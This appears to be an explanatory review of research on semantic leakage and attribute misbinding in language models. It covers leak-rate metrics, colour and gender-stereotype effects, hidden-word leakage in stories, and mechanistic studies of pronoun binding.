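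The leaking word doesn't have to describe anything in the prompt. In one prompt, someone "gave him the green light" for a project and later received an invitation in a colored envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green. In another, a woman got cold feet before speaking and hurt herself the next day. GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle.

### Measuring leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts that each contain a concept likely to leak, and paired each with a control prompt without it. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o gave "eucalyptus leaves". The control prompt is just "His favorite food is". Suppose the model continues it with "pizza". A separate program then measures how similar each answer is in meaning to "koalas":

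score = 1 if sim(koalas, eucalyptus leaves) > sim(koalas, pizza), 0 if it is smaller, 0.5 if they are equal

The Leak-Rate is the average score over all prompts, as a percentage. If the concept has no influence, either answer is equally likely to be closer to it, so the expected rate is 50%. A rate of 75% can therefore mean that the concept influenced only half of the answers and chance decided the rest. The score also does not measure the size of the difference, so a slight shift toward "koalas" counts as much as an answer about eucalyptus leaves.

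Gonen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all now old. The Leak-Rate was between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions. By one measure, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. The researchers suggest that this training may reward more specific answers, which give associations more opportunity to appear.

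Two people who did not know the experiment's purpose also judged which answers were closer to the concept. Based on their judgments, the Leak-Rate was 66.7% for the largest Llama 3 model, somewhat below the 71% to 77% measured automatically. For GPT-4o, the human-judged rates were 71% to 78% in Chinese, in Hebrew and in prompts that began in one of these languages and ended in English. In the mixed prompts, the concept and the answer were mostly in different languages, so the model was not just repeating a word.

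### A blue pan and a white fence

In one of the longer tests, Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a recipe for a blue pan, and it suggested blueberry pancakes, to be made "using your blue pan". The model attached the color to the right object, but the color also influenced its choice of food. The researchers repeated the test with five colors and removed every mention of the colored pan before measuring similarity. The Leak-Rate was still 58% to 74%.

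*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested whether the color a text gives one object influences the color a model gives another. For example, after a sentence about white clouds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 continued "The fence was painted" with "white and weathered". The table gives the Leak-Rate for 330 prompts of this kind, with two measures of similarity.

| Qwen2.5 model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT |
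|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 56.3 | 51.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 70.4 | 66.4 |
| 3 billion | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| 7 billion | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter model has a high Leak-Rate mostly because it repeats the color it was given. After a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The smaller models often wrote the same continuation whatever the color, and such continuations cannot count as leaks. A low Leak-Rate is therefore not evidence that a model assigns colors correctly.

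Describing the fence as white is leakage but not misbinding, because the prompt doesn't specify the fence's color. It would be misbinding if the prompt had said the fence was green.

### Changing who likes koalas

A model might also connect koalas with eucalyptus because it infers what the person is like. Someone who likes koalas might have unusual tastes, although the inference is weak. If leakage depends on this kind of inference, it should largely disappear when somebody else in the prompt is the one who likes koalas.

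In October 2026, Chen, West and Gonen tested this with 246 concepts in *Guilt by Association*. One version of each prompt uses the same name twice, as in "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is". Another uses two names, so Henry likes koalas but the model completes a sentence about Michael's favorite food. A third uses "he" and "his", as in the original study.

The tests covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine models had a Leak-Rate above 50% when the names differed, and the rates barely changed between the base and instruction-tuned versions. Four of the nine leaked more when the names differed than when they matched.

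Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage does not depend on the model building a profile of one person. Their result is strong evidence that a profile is unnecessary, but a model might still use one when the names match. The Leak-Rate records only which answer is closer to the concept, so it could also miss differences in how strong the influence is. If Michael's food is only slightly related to koalas and Henry's is eucalyptus, both prompts get the same score.

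### Association and misbinding

Misbinding could also explain why leakage persists. A model that wrongly took Michael to be the one who likes koalas might then choose a food to suit him. The table shows what three explanations predict, including how the model would answer if asked directly who likes koalas.

| Explanation | Leakage when the names match | Leakage when they differ | Who likes koalas? |
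|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers a person's tastes from what the text says about that person | Yes | No | Henry |
| The model also attaches the koalas to Michael | Yes | Yes | Michael, at least sometimes |
| "Koalas" makes related words more likely everywhere | Yes | Yes | Henry |

If leakage depended on which person the model connects with koalas, changing the name should affect it, unless the model almost always connects the wrong person. Such consistent errors are unlikely with only two people and one stated preference. Even LLaMA-30B, an older model, nearly always linked two people to the right countries in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. Association therefore explains the result better: the word makes related words more probable regardless of whom it is about.

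A model could answer "Who likes yellow?" correctly and still give the wrong person a job driving a school bus. Neither Gonen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues asked this question, so their results do not show whether the models linked each description to the right person. Researchers could ask it in a separate run, so that it does not affect the continuation, and then measure leakage only on prompts where the model names the right person. If the Leak-Rate stayed the same, misbinding could not be the main cause.

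Bogdan and Lindsey found that information about one person can affect some of a model's answers while barely affecting its answer to a direct question. Changing the trace of the previous character's trait in Qwen3-32B's states made the model more or less likely to report that two neighboring characters had opposite traits. But replacing the states at the next character's words had almost no effect on whether the model said that anyone in the list was tall. They did not test leakage, so their experiment shows only that this kind of separation is possible.

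The models may also be following a reasonable expectation that neighboring sentences are related. A writer who mentions koalas and then food may be about to connect them. Smilga points out that such associations can make a text richer and more varied. They are a problem when the answer should depend on facts about Michael.

### Walking past a cosmetics store

Chen and colleagues used the same idea to study gender stereotypes. In one condition, a person has a direct connection with something stereotypically male or female, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the other, the person only encounters it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The model then has to give the person's likely gender. The study used 124 such concepts, which also include occupations, sports and academic fields.

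When a sentence described someone encountering a female-associated concept, 34.8% of answers were "female", compared with 14.2% for a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street. Averaged over male and female concepts, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person had a direct connection with the concept.

For the four base models, the researchers also measured which pronoun was likely to come next, before any question about gender. They compared the odds of a female and a male word:

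shift = log(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − log(P(female) / P(male)) with the neutral sentence

They reversed the sign for male-associated concepts, so a positive shift always means a move toward the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 for a direct connection and 0.66 for an encounter. These shifts multiply the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 and 1.9. The shift for an encounter is 81% of the shift for a direct connection, ranging from 63% in Qwen to 92% in Mistral.

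Shopping at a cosmetics store is much stronger evidence of a person's gender than walking past one, so the small difference between the two shifts suggests that the models respond largely to the store itself. However, the neutral sentences did not match the others perfectly, and even gender-neutral places such as a coffee shop moved the models slightly toward female words. This bias mostly cancels out in the average over male and female concepts, but it affects the results for each group.

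These prompts contain only one person, so the model cannot attach the store to the wrong person. It could still misread the relation and treat someone who walked past the store as a customer. Asking the model whether the person had bought anything would help rule that out.

### Leakage in longer texts

The models in Chen and colleagues' study are mostly small, but larger models from 2026 leak too. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a word such as "violin" and asked for a short story. A second run of the same model then saw two stories and had to choose the one whose writer had been given a particular word. When the writer was not told to hide the word, four models, including GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 97% to 100% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

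The condition where the instructions said not to mention the word or hint at it is a better test of unwanted influence, because a writer could reasonably take "Your word is 'violin'" as a suggested theme. None of the stories contained the word, but readers still matched it to the right story in 64% to 79% of cases for five of seven models. For the other two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers were right less than half the time. Holtzman and West interpret this as an inverted signal, because a reader that chooses the wrong story more often than chance is still responding to something in the text.

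Short jokes showed no leakage because, as with the small Qwen models, the answers varied too little. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so readers could not tell from the joke which of those words it had been given.

Assistants that store facts about their users have a related problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions for which some of the stored facts were irrelevant. In the median model, those facts inappropriately influenced the answer in 53% of the test cases. The researchers searched for cases that caused this failure, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The stored facts were all about the user, so a model can attribute a fact to the right person and still use it where it is irrelevant.

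### Three influences on a pronoun

The koala prompts do not include what Michael likes to eat, so no stated fact competes with the association. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, June 2026) studies a task where the text does contain the answer. The task involves pronouns and occupations, so it is related to the problem of adjectives but does not test it.

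In one text, a technician uses the pronoun "they". The next sentence mentions a customer and uses "she". The model then has to supply the pronoun in a new sentence about the technician. Each of the three possible answers corresponds to a different influence:

| Answer | Influence |
|---|---|
| they | Binding, because the text links this pronoun to the technician |
| she | Recency, because this is the last pronoun in the text |
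| he | Stereotype, because the models associate technicians with men |

Calling the technician "she" would be a misbinding, because the text uses that pronoun for the customer. Calling the technician "he" resembles semantic leakage, because "he" does not appear in the text and comes from an association with the word "technician".

The researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that carry each influence (binding, recency and stereotype). They copied only those directions from one run to another and checked whether the pronoun changed as expected for that influence. They found directions for all three in the six models they tested this way. The recency directions were distinct from the other two sets, which overlapped. Both binding and stereotype connect a pronoun with an occupation, binding through the text and stereotype through training.

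Trinley and colleagues then combined the influences in a formula:

score of pronoun a = w · [a = g] + u · [a = r] + v · [a = s]

Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The brackets and fitted weights work as in the formula from *Mixing Mechanisms*, except that u and v can differ between pronouns. Across ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the formula accounted for 91% to 99.5% of behavior.

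These percentages measure how similar the predicted probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" were to the observed ones, not how many answers the formula predicted correctly. High scores are also easy to get on this measure, since binding alone scored between 70% and 98%. Removing binding from the full formula lowered the score by at most 2.4 points, and in one model raised it by 2.2 points. Removing both recency and stereotype usually lowered the score the most.

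The formula may understate binding, because the directions for binding overlap with those for stereotype. In a separate test on OLMo-2-1B, disabling 11 attention heads that seem to carry the link between occupation and pronoun reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by about 7 percentage points. The researchers think stereotypes use the same heads, so this test does not separate the two influences either.

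A model that writes the wrong pronoun may therefore still have linked the technician with "they", but more weakly than the other influences. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 Medium, where one head promotes "brown" whether or not the pencil is brown.

### Wrong answers when the link is present

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked for cases where a model holds the right link but gives the wrong answer. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs are random and change every time, so the model cannot use associations from training to find the answer. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

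Fourteen models made enough errors to study. When these models answered incorrectly, a probe on the state at the end of the question still identified the right word in about 32% of cases on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random from the eight words in the list. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn, the probe identified the right word about 50% of the time on average, with a range from 11% to 98% across the 16 models. A probe that detected only which words were in the text would score 12.5%, so in most models the probe was also detecting which word the question required.

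They also used the probe to correct the models. On lists of six pairs, whenever the model and the probe disagreed, they moved the model's state away from its answer and toward the probe's. They considered only the six words in the list as possible answers, so every error was a misbinding. The method spoiled some correct answers, because the probe was sometimes wrong, but accuracy still rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. At least some of the misbindings therefore occurred even though the information needed to avoid them was available.

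Newer closed models have had fewer tests of this kind. The closest is Bogdan and Lindsey's, which uses a sentence where Alice prepares and Bob consumes the same food. They counted only answers that named one of the two objects in the text, so every error paired a person and verb with the wrong object. Most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence, and they also did better when "food" came before both names. The difficulty therefore depended on the wording, not just on the number of people and objects.

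No published test appears to measure how often the leading chat models of late 2026 assign an adjective to the wrong noun in plain text. Such a test would have to record what kind of error a model makes. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that read images. It counts a wrong answer as misbinding only if the answer names a neighboring object's color, and it separates these answers from random errors and from colors absent from the image.

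A text version could also measure leakage with the same prompts. Suppose a text says that Ann has a yellow car and Tom has a blue one. The researchers would ask the model for the color of Tom's car in one run and to invent a job for Tom in another. If the model made Tom a school bus driver but correctly called his car blue, "yellow" would have leaked without misbinding.
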